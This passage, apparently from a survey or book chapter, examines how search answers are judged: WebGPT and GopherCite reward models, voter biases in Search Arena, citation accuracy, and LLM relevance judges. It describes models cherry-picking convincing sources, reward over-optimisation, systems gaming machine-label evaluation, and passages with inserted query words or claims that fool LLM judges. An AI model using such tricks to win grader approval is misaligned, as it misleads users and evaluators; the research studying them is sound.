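The team's main results come from best-of-64 selection with the largest imitation model. People preferred the selected answer to an unselected one from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, without selection, only 58% of the time. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, so selection gained more than twice as much.

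Selection also used far more computation. Each of the 64 attempts could involve up to 100 browsing actions, so one displayed answer could require up to 6,400. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, a moderate amount of selection generally worked best. The efficient number of candidates was 4 for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

Human ratings were too expensive for testing every possible n, so the team trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to grade the first one's selections. They also avoided generating a fresh batch of answers for every n. If we generate N answers and sort them by the first model's score, lowest first, the answer in position i is the winner of a random group of n with probability

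C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the second model's scores with these weights estimates the quality of best-of-2 from all four answers at once. The estimates predicted human preference well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic at large enough n, because selection would eventually over-optimise the second model as well.

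Labellers also preferred the selected answers 56% of the time to answers that human contractors had written with the same browser. Imitation alone would normally be expected to reach at most about 50%, so this is good evidence that the preference labels helped. But the labellers followed the same procedure as in training, so any error they habitually missed could count in the model's favour in both training and evaluation.

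A comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers used new contractors and much shorter instructions. The team removed the references from WebGPT's answers and told the contractors to use a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious to them. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. This test was more independent in some ways, but the competing answers were weaker. Many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, and some Reddit answers relied on links that the contractors weren't allowed to open. Differences in style could also reveal which answer was WebGPT's. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% result more meaningful.

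### Why selection beat reinforcement learning

Both methods used the same reward model, so the difference between 68% and 58% needs some explanation. Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons:

- Having many attempts at a question may help simply because it uses more computation.
- The web is unpredictable. With selection, the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found afterwards, while a single attempt has to live with its early choices.
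- Most of the reward model's training answers came from imitation models and from selection. It may therefore have been harder to over-optimise through selection than through reinforcement learning, which produces less familiar answers.
- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and selection has hardly any.

The team didn't run experiments to separate these explanations, but the third fits the distances involved. Reinforcement learning improved the answers less than best-of-64 did, even though it moved them much further from the imitation model. The team stopped reinforcement learning of the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 from the imitation model, whereas the standard formula puts best-of-64 at no more than 3.17.

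Combining reinforcement learning with selection brought little benefit over selection alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and the same reward model's errors affect both stages. Careful tuning of the imitation model, the starting point for reinforcement learning, closed much of the gap that the team had originally seen between the two.

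### Did the answers become more truthful?

TruthfulQA is a set of short questions designed to catch answers that repeat common misconceptions. The best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 at any size, but worse than people. GPT-3 could get credit for truth without answering the question. With one prompt, the largest version replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it quoted an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

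The TruthfulQA result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model, because WebGPT could also search the web and GPT-3 could not. A test on trivia questions suggests that searching helped a great deal by itself. Output from the imitation model, without any selection, raised GPT-3's accuracy on that test from 58.7% to 69.5%.

Nakano and colleagues also believe that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly because labellers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. The remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. A labeller who misses such a mistake may prefer the answer containing it, and the reward model then learns from that preference.

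Training a model to answer with references rewards it for finding sources that labellers find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. OpenAI reported early signs of this cherry-picking when it announced WebGPT, and expected a sufficiently capable model to do more of it. It also warned that citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide basic errors.

WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions. To test this, the team took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question for each. The affirming question about the moon landing was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, although 60 questions are too few for a firm conclusion. The models explicitly rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the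 wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

A smaller test shows how selection can preserve an assumption. The team generated 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?", a question that doesn't mention America. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, while only four focused on another named culture. Best-of-64 would have displayed the answer with the highest reward score, which noted that there is no typical *American* wedding.

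### GopherCite and declining to answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which replied "I don't know" instead of showing its top-scored answer whenever that answer's reward score fell below a fixed threshold.

GopherCite was a 280-billion-parameter model that answered from Google results and backed each answer with a word-for-word quote. Raters marked whether an answer was plausible, meaning reasonable and on topic, and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. As with WebGPT, they weren't supposed to look anything up. The 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from 33,242 pairs, 5,817 of them from an existing fact-checking dataset. It learned to predict both the preferences and whether each answer was plausible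 and supported.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
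| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Selection again brought large gains. It is less clear whether to combine it with reinforcement learning, because the combination did worse on one dataset and better on the other, and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learning model fell as the number of candidates grew.

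Declining about 30% of questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. The reward score was also a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability the answering model assigned to its own answer.

The threshold withholds some good answers along with the bad ones, and we can estimate how many from the rounded figures. Out of 100 Natural Questions queries, answering everything gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Answering 70 at 90% gives 63 good and 7 bad, so the system avoids 13 bad answers and withholds 17 good ones. On ELI5, it avoids 19 bad answers and withholds 11 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. I expect most people would accept the trade for questions about food safety, but perhaps not for film trivia.

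One threshold worked for all questions, which is a little surprising because Bradley-Terry scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same query. GopherCite's reward model also learned to judge answers individually, which may have made its scores more comparable across questions, but Menick and colleagues don't report testing this explanation.

A threshold on this score also can't guarantee that answers are true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative, barely more than the 21.2% for the original model without search. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A correct answer would have been hard to support because few pages deny that the drink makes people grow wings. Menick and colleagues also didn't try to filter out unreliable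 sources, whereas WebGPT's labellers had to rate how trustworthy the references were.

Later work has partly replaced human preference labels with AI feedback, as in *UltraFeedback*, and has started to test whether answers are correct separately from whether their sources support them. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) evaluated the correctness and usefulness of a system's answers to 94 difficult queries from Tencent's search engine. The researchers gave the grading model, GPT-4.1, examples of wrong answers with the mistakes pointed out, so it didn't have to find every error on its own.

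## What people prefer when they rate generated search answers

Members of the public who vote on search answers tend to choose longer answers with more citations, including citations that don't support the claims next to them. Unlike WebGPT's labellers, these voters get no written instructions on which qualities to prioritize, so a reward model trained on their votes learns whatever they like.

### Length and citations in Search Arena

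Search Arena is the part of the voting site Arena where models can search the web. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side with clickable citations, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed its first seven weeks in *Search Arena*. In that time, the team at the University of California, Berkeley collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the users' queries were factual lookups, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions. By 29 January 2026, Arena (2026) listed 183,043 votes.

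Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers, such as length, to the Bradley-Terry model to see which ones were associated with winning. They also estimated a separate strength for each competing model, so the coefficient for length doesn't simply reflect a tendency of better models to write more.

That coefficient was 0.334, which means nothing until we know the units. The analysis follows a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an article by the group that ran the site at the time. The method starts from the relative difference between the two answers:

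(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, applied the same method to votes on chat models and spelled out the remaining step, which is to standardise the relative difference across all comparisons. One unit is therefore one standard deviation, and the sigmoid turns a coefficient into a probability. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a standard deviation ahead on a feature, its chance of winning is:

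- for length: 1 / (1 + e^−0.334) = 0.58
- for number of citations, with a coefficient of 0.209: 1 / (1 + e^−0.209) = 0.55

Both are modest advantages over 50%. The difference in word count they correspond to depends on how much answer lengths vary. An answer twice as long as its rival has a relative length difference of one third. If that were one standard deviation, the longer answer would have a 58% chance of winning, and if it were two, a 66% chance.

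On factual lookups the length coefficient was only 0.156, or 54%. The drop suggests that some of the preference for length is a preference for completeness, which matters less when the user wants a single date or name. We might expect a preference for length alone to be the same for every kind of query.

Other voting data also suggest that raw win rates exaggerate the effect of length. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. After adjusting for model strength, lists, headers and bold text, the length coefficient was 0.169, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, so length by itself may have had no effect. In the second round the coefficient was 0.394, clearly above zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. Adjusting for formatting, length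 and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks, but there was no sign that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. It may therefore be a mistake to treat a preference for long answers purely as a bias and subtract it.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Longer answers tend to have more citations, but length and number of citations each seem to affect which answer people prefer. In an early analysis of 7,000 Search Arena votes, Arena included length, number of citations and type of source in the same statistical model, and only length and number of citations remained statistically significant. But the number of citations is far from decisive, since models that reason before answering generally won more often than the others, even though they cited fewer sources than otherwise similar models.

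The type of source had smaller effects in the full dataset. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media received slightly more votes (coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07), and those that cited Wikipedia received slightly fewer (−0.07, or a win rate of about 48%). Miroyan and colleagues looked through rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest two reasons: its articles are often long and broad, and they are poorly suited to questions about current events. If so, voters were judging Wikipedia's relevance rather than its reliability.

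A voter can see the number of citations at a glance but has to open the pages to find out whether they support the answer. To test whether support affected votes, the team took about 100 conversations from each of eight query categories and downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents for 780 conversations. A Gemini model paired claims in the answers with the pages cited for them and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The team then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley-Terry model.

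Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, and both convert to a 57% win rate. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but the sample is rather small to support that. Even if all 780 conversations ended in a vote, each coefficient would have a margin of error of about 0.14, so supporting citations could have a noticeably larger effect than irrelevant ones. There is stronger evidence that irrelevant citations don't reduce an answer's votes.

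It is also unclear whether the irrelevant citations themselves led people to vote for an answer, because nobody assigned them to answers at random. An answer with many of them may also be longer, cover more points or draw on a deeper search, and people may have voted for those qualities. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. An experiment could test whether the citations affect votes by showing some voters an answer with an irrelevant citation and others the same answer without it.

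A reward model that can't check the cited pages may learn to score irrelevant citations highly if answers containing them tend to win in the training labels, even if the citations aren't why those answers won.

### How often citations support the claims

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations of four commercial engines in early 2023. The 1,450 queries included past Google searches, Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. For each answer, an annotator used a five-point scale to rate how fluent and cohesive it was, and how helpful and informative (its perceived utility). The annotator then judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

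| Product | Fluency | Perceived utility | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat received the highest ratings for both fluency and utility, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

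Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between perceived utility and citation precision (the last column). The four pairs of averages in the table reproduce that figure, so it is based on four data points. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from almost −1 to +0.07. Even a secure correlation between products would provide little evidence about how to rank answers to a single query, where answers with more accurate citations could easily have higher perceived utility.

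The proposed explanation is that Bing Chat copied its sources more closely than the other products did, which made its citations accurate, but the copied text didn't always address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, it repeated statements about biological evolution. Annotators had good reason to find such an answer unhelpful, even if its sources supported it.

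Citations are probably more accurate now, at least in Google's product. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used trending US searches from March and April 2026 to collect 7,583 of the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages its summary cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they reviewed.

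The rise from 51.5% to 89.0% overstates the progress. In 2026 a claim counted as supported if any page cited in the summary supported it, while in 2023 a sentence needed support from its own citations. A sentence can also contain several claims, and if each of three claims independently had an 89% chance of support, the whole sentence would have only a 70% chance. The products and queries differed too, and more than a third of the Google summaries answered queries about sport.

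Even with 89% of claims supported, the average summary still contained 1.4 unsupported claims out of about 13. Results for other systems may be much worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support.

Better sources wouldn't necessarily fix this, since the credibility of Google's sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully the summaries reported them. The share of credible sources also varied by assistant and topic, from 71.4% to 86.3% in an audit cited by the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

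### When nearly every answer is fluent

The four average fluency scores from 2023 are within 0.19 points of each other. Only differences between scores affect a ranking, so a quality that every candidate has equally doesn't change the order, no matter how much people care about it. If each point of fluency added a full point to the reward score, the most fluent product would beat the least fluent one only 55% of the time, assuming they were otherwise equal. Individual answers vary more than these averages, but with an average of 4.48 out of 5, few can have scored far below 5.

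*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found the same limit in ratings of product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and another group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, factual errors had a much smaller one, and errors in grammar or spelling had none.

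People presumably do mind bad grammar, but only about 1% of the texts contained grammatical errors, too few for the regression to detect an effect. A reward model trained on such texts likewise learns almost nothing about how heavily to penalise an ungrammatical answer, because nearly all the pairs it is trained on contain only grammatical ones.

Fluency in a broader sense can still distinguish answers, as ease of following did for WebGPT's labellers. In the French votes, each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text. Five-point ratings of single answers are probably too coarse to capture differences that people notice when they read two answers side by side.

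### Confident wording and missed errors

Clumsy writing can warn readers that an answer is unreliable. When nearly every answer reads well, readers lose that warning, and any remaining errors may be harder to notice. The best evidence for this concerns confident wording, which is related to fluency but distinct from it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then looked for errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

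| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in cautious texts at more than half the rate that researchers did, but in assertive texts at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The crowdworkers therefore rated the assertive texts as the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them.

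The researchers' own figures are less certain. They checked about 60 texts in each of five writing styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But none of this easily explains why crowdworkers missed so many more errors when the tone was assertive.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. Confident wording may raise the ratings, or better texts may sound more confident. If the first explanation is even partly right, preference labels favor confident answers both because people like confidence and because it hides mistakes that would have lost the answer votes.

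Relevance can also distort judgments of truth. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their overall impression of a text apparently influenced their ratings of its separate qualities.

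In the rice example, answer A benefits from all of this. A labeller might have been more likely to look up its two-week figure if the answer had said "I'm not sure, but perhaps up to two weeks".

### What users know about their own questions

Users' votes are still worth taking seriously because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only the person who wrote a query knows what they wanted from it. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge may have a week's worth to store, so answer C, about freezing, could be the most useful of the three. An expert who didn't know this would probably mark it as irrelevant. WebGPT's labellers also lacked this knowledge, since they were judging answers to other people's questions.

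Three experts also judged 100 Search Arena comparisons and agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, not counting ties. The margin of error for a sample this size is at least 9 points, so the result is compatible with the 73% agreement between WebGPT's labellers. It shows that users weren't voting at random, which would give 50% agreement, but not who was right in the other 32% of cases. The expert may have misread what the user wanted, or the user may have missed an error.

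Knowing what they meant to ask mostly helps people judge whether an answer is relevant. People who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they have no such advantage in judging whether it is true.

Voters do seem to respond somewhat to substance. In the ordinary chat arena, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall in 544 votes, but people preferred the search version on factual lookups (p = 0.012). Citations can't explain that preference, though the search version's more precise dates and figures might have looked convincing whether or not they were right.

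Accuracy on simple facts explains little of the difference between search models. Ten of them correctly answered 89% to 93% of a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. One of OpenAI's smaller models had the lowest win rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, though the OpenAI model was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA (91.2% against 90.6%). Accuracy on such questions also has a ceiling, and most Search Arena queries aren't requests for a single fact, so the votes must depend on other qualities.

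A reward model usually can't recover the intent behind a vote, because its input is only the query and the answer. If 40% of the people who type a query about storing rice want the best way to store a large batch and the rest want to know how many days it keeps, even the most accurate reward model possible would rank the answer with the number of days first for everyone.

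## How machine relevance labels compare with human assessors

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how relevance is judged at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. The person who invents a search topic traditionally also judges the documents for it. Each team runs its system on the same collection, the organisers pool the top results from all the systems, and the assessor grades the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. A typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, but researchers can then reuse the grades to score new systems.

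Recent TREC tasks have used four grades:

- **0:** the passage has nothing to do with the query
- **1:** it seems related but contains no part of an answer
- **2:** it contains at least a partial answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material
- **3:** it is dedicated to the query and contains at least a partial answer

On this scale, the rice answer about freezing would get a 1 because it is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Relevance also differs from usefulness. Assessors grade each document independently, so a second page that repeats the first gets the same grade, though it adds little for someone who has read the first. The scale has no criterion for truth either, so the cookery blog with its two-week figure could get a 3.

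### Language models as assessors

Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of Bing's offline quality measurements since late 2022. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas and colleagues (2023) chose prompts using feedback from real searchers and found the resulting labels more accurate than those of any third-party labeller. They used a private version of GPT-4, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reproduced the method as an open tool in *UMBRELA*. Its prompt lists four relevance grades and includes instructions to consider the searcher's likely intent, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is.

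In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tried UMBRELA with GPT-4o in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where systems retrieve text and write answers from it. The study covered 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. NIST assessors graded 27 topics without seeing the machine labels. The table shows the average number of passages per topic at each grade.

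| Grade | NIST assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave a 3 to 384 passages that they graded 2, and to 263 that they also graded 3. But the assessors were sometimes wrong. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA gave it a 0.

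Researchers usually measure agreement on single labels with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *TRUE* (2025), which tested labels for both relevance and usefulness, reports kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models and found kappas of 0.09 to 0.24 on a four-grade scale, and 0.16 to 0.42 when the models only had to choose between relevant and irrelevant.

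The 2025 TREC track was harder, with queries several sentences long and assessors who graded each passage by how many parts of the query it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 sets of machine labels with the assessors' grades, and the highest kappa was 0.21.

Human assessors also disagree with one another, so a modest kappa doesn't necessarily mean the model labels poorly. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that most of the more capable models they tested agreed with NIST assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier studies. The models were cheap to run, with one open model labelling about 4,200 passages for $2.63.

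### Why system rankings agree better than labels

Machine and human labels rank whole systems in nearly the same order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the 2024 track, the rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and the assessors' labels had a tau of 0.89, so they ordered about one pair in eighteen differently. In 2025, the top two systems and the bottom four were the same under human and machine labels.

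Suppose, for example, that systems X and Y each return 100 passages, of which 60 are relevant for X and 40 for Y. A lenient labeller marks 90% of the relevant passages as relevant, but also 60% of the irrelevant ones.

- **X:** 54 relevant passages + 24 irrelevant ones = a score of 78
- **Y:** 36 relevant passages + 36 irrelevant ones = a score of 72

The labeller is right about only 130 of the 200 passages (kappa 0.30), yet system X still has the higher average score. If the labeller's errors are random, X wins about 85% of the time, and it would almost always win with 1,000 passages from each system.

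In this example, the labeller shrinks a gap of 20 points to 6. It would shrink a gap of 2 points to 0.6, which chance could easily reverse. This makes it hard to compare the best systems, which tend to have similar scores. Rankings can also go wrong if the labeller's error rates differ between systems. If Y's irrelevant passages were unusually convincing and the labeller marked 90% of them as relevant, Y would score 90 and beat X.

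For single topics in the 2024 track, tau averaged only 0.55, so the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for about 22% of system pairs. A reward model choosing an answer to one query has only one score for each candidate, so errors have even less chance to average out. High agreement on system rankings is therefore weak evidence that a model can pick the best answer.

Agreement can also depend on how researchers turn labels into a system's score. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work on Brazilian Portuguese in which machine labels reproduced the human ranking of systems on measures that give more weight to results near the top, but not on two measures that only count relevant documents in the top ten.

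### When the same kind of model ranks and judges

Soboroff argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since both predict whether a document is relevant. If a language model is a good enough assessor, a search system could use it as a ranker. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports this with the reverse case, using models built to rank search results as assessors. These models agreed with TREC assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did in about 40% of comparisons.

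No system can score higher than the answer key, so Soboroff concludes that using machine labels as the key makes the labelling model the ceiling on measurable performance. A better system would lose marks wherever it corrected the key's mistakes. An imperfect key can still rank many systems correctly, though. If a key is right about 90% of documents, a perfect system would agree with it 90% of the time, while a system that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree 74% of the time. But a system that copied the key, mistakes included, would score 100% and rank above the perfect system.

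*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows that a system can exploit automatic evaluation in practice. To do this, Clarke's team entered a system in the 2024 track that ordered its results by GPT-4o's relevance judgments. It ranked 5th by machine labels and 28th by human ones.

They then simulated every team doing something similar, by reordering each system's results with UMBRELA's labels and scoring them with the same labels. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the human and machine labels disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by machine labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

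The reordering improved the results, according to the human assessors. UMBRELA was a good ranker, but its labels could no longer measure how good the ranking was.

Even without the simulation, tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of that disagreement may be noise, because the assessors graded only 27 topics. Nobody had a second person grade the same topics, so how well two human assessors would have agreed about those 20 systems is unknown. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees in which people's disagreements about relevance didn't affect the order of systems, but that finding may not hold for systems this close together.

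Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues raised the circularity objection in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) and suggested two replies. The judging model might be too expensive to use for retrieval, or it might have information that the ranker lacks. They noted that the first reply fails if a system uses the judge to reorder just a few documents. Best-of-n selection does much the same with a few candidate answers, so the first reply is weak there too. The second is stronger. Soboroff accepts machine labels from a model trained on human judgments for the same topics, provided the systems under test haven't seen those judgments. He also accepts that machine labels may be useful as noisy training data, which is closer to how developers use labels for reward models.

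### Passages that only look relevant

Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages models wrongly marked as relevant often contained the query's words. To test whether these words caused the errors, they made 100-word passages of random words and inserted a query at a random position. Every one of these passages should score 0 for relevance, but with a basic prompt, GPT-4 marked about 26% of them as perfectly relevant.

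They also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the NIST assessors had judged irrelevant. These passages fooled GPT-4 more often, but it usually raised the grade only to 1. GPT-4o resisted the nonsense passages much better. Most of the larger models also ignored an inserted sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer.

Alaofi and colleagues found that a labeller's agreement with human assessors only partly indicated how easily it could be fooled. Labellers using the basic prompt had good kappas but were especially easy to fool. Ordinary test passages presumably contain few deliberate tricks, so a labeller can do well on them and still be easy to fool.

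*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that inserted query words had little effect on two other language-model judges but inserted sentences misled them badly, so a judge that resists one kind of manipulation may still be vulnerable to another.

Yu and colleagues found a bias towards longer text as well. They had Gemini shorten passages and check that the meaning was unchanged, and the four small models tended to grade the shortened versions lower. Expanding a passage raised the grade if it had been low, but sometimes lowered it if it had been high.

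Sending people only the cases where the model is unsure, an aim described in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), wouldn't have worked well as a safeguard with these four models. On one dataset, Qwen's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly marked a passage as relevant and 0.976 when it was wrong. The models also often changed their preference between two passages when the order was reversed, and in about 75% of these cases their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

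### Grading answers written on the spot

Assessors can grade a web page once and reuse the grade for years, but a generated answer may never appear again in the same form. TREC therefore grades answers by "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. In the 2025 track, language models extracted nuggets from relevant documents and marked each as vital or merely helpful, and assessors then edited the list. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports.

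For the rice query, the vital nuggets might be the UK limit of one day and the US limit of 3 to 4 days. Answer B would then get full marks and answer A none, however engaging its style. But these scores depend on where the nuggets come from. If the cookery blog were among the relevant documents, "up to two weeks" could also be listed as a nugget.

Matching answers to nuggets also requires judgment, and GPT-4.1 gave more credit than human assessors did. With the same edited nuggets, one leading system scored 0.37 when assessors did the matching and 0.50 when GPT-4.1 did it. The systems still ranked in a similar order.

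The track separately measured whether cited passages supported an answer's sentences. The system with the best support score (0.84) had the lowest nugget score (0.06), and the system with the highest nugget score (0.39) had a support score of 0.36. The assessors checked support on 17 topics and nuggets on 22, but differences this large suggest that neither score can replace the other.

Another method compares a new answer with documents that people have already graded. Heineking, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Generated Answers*, used 50 health queries and 6,692 web documents with expert grades for relevance, readability and credibility. They chose the ranking model that best reproduced those grades, had it rank each generated answer among the documents, and calculated

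score = 1 − (number of documents ranked above the answer) / (number of graded documents)

A doctor on the research team also ranked four generated answers and one web document for each of 20 queries. The average tau between the doctor's rankings and the ranking model's was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.78. On average, the two disagreed on about two of the ten pairs for each query.

The set included answers from GPT-2, an old and weak model, which should have made some of the comparisons easy. The method does not separate strong models well. ChatGPT averaged 0.998 and the much smaller Llama-2 7B averaged 0.995, because their answers usually ranked above nearly every document. Two candidate answers that both rank above every document get the same perfect score, even if one is much better.

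### Pages rewritten for answer engines

Publishers benefit from knowing what makes an answer engine use one page more than another. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoGEO, a system that automates this analysis. For each query, AutoGEO compares the page that contributed most to an answer with the page that contributed least. A language model explains the difference, and AutoGEO combines thousands of these explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively or giving step-by-step instructions. Another model then rewrites pages to follow the rules.

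The engine had five pages to draw on for each query, so an even share of the answer would be 20% per page. On research questions with a Gemini engine, rewriting a page raised its average share, weighted by position in the answer, from 20.2% to 43.8%. Rewriting for fluency alone raised the share to 27.8%, more than any of the eight other simple rewriting methods tested. Adding keywords raised it to only 22.7%, and slightly reduced it on another dataset.

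The answers mostly stayed as good as before, and some measures improved slightly, but there were exceptions. With a Claude engine, for example, a measure of how faithful answers were to their sources fell from 96.5% to 85.0%.

A smaller version of AutoGEO, trained partly to preserve each page's key points, still achieved a share of 38.5%, so much of the gain probably came from presentation rather than new information. If so, a page's share of the answer reflects its relevance less than whether its publisher has learned the rules.

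Wu and colleagues rewrote one page at a time, but the five shares can't all double. If every publisher rewrote their pages equally well, the average share would return to 20%, and an engine could no longer use the rules to tell the pages apart. Until then, publishers who rewrite have an advantage whether or not their facts are right. For example, the cookery blog could keep its two-week figure, add headings, storage steps and a thorough explanation, and supply more of the answer than the official advice does.

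## How often reward models agree with the preferred answer on benchmarks

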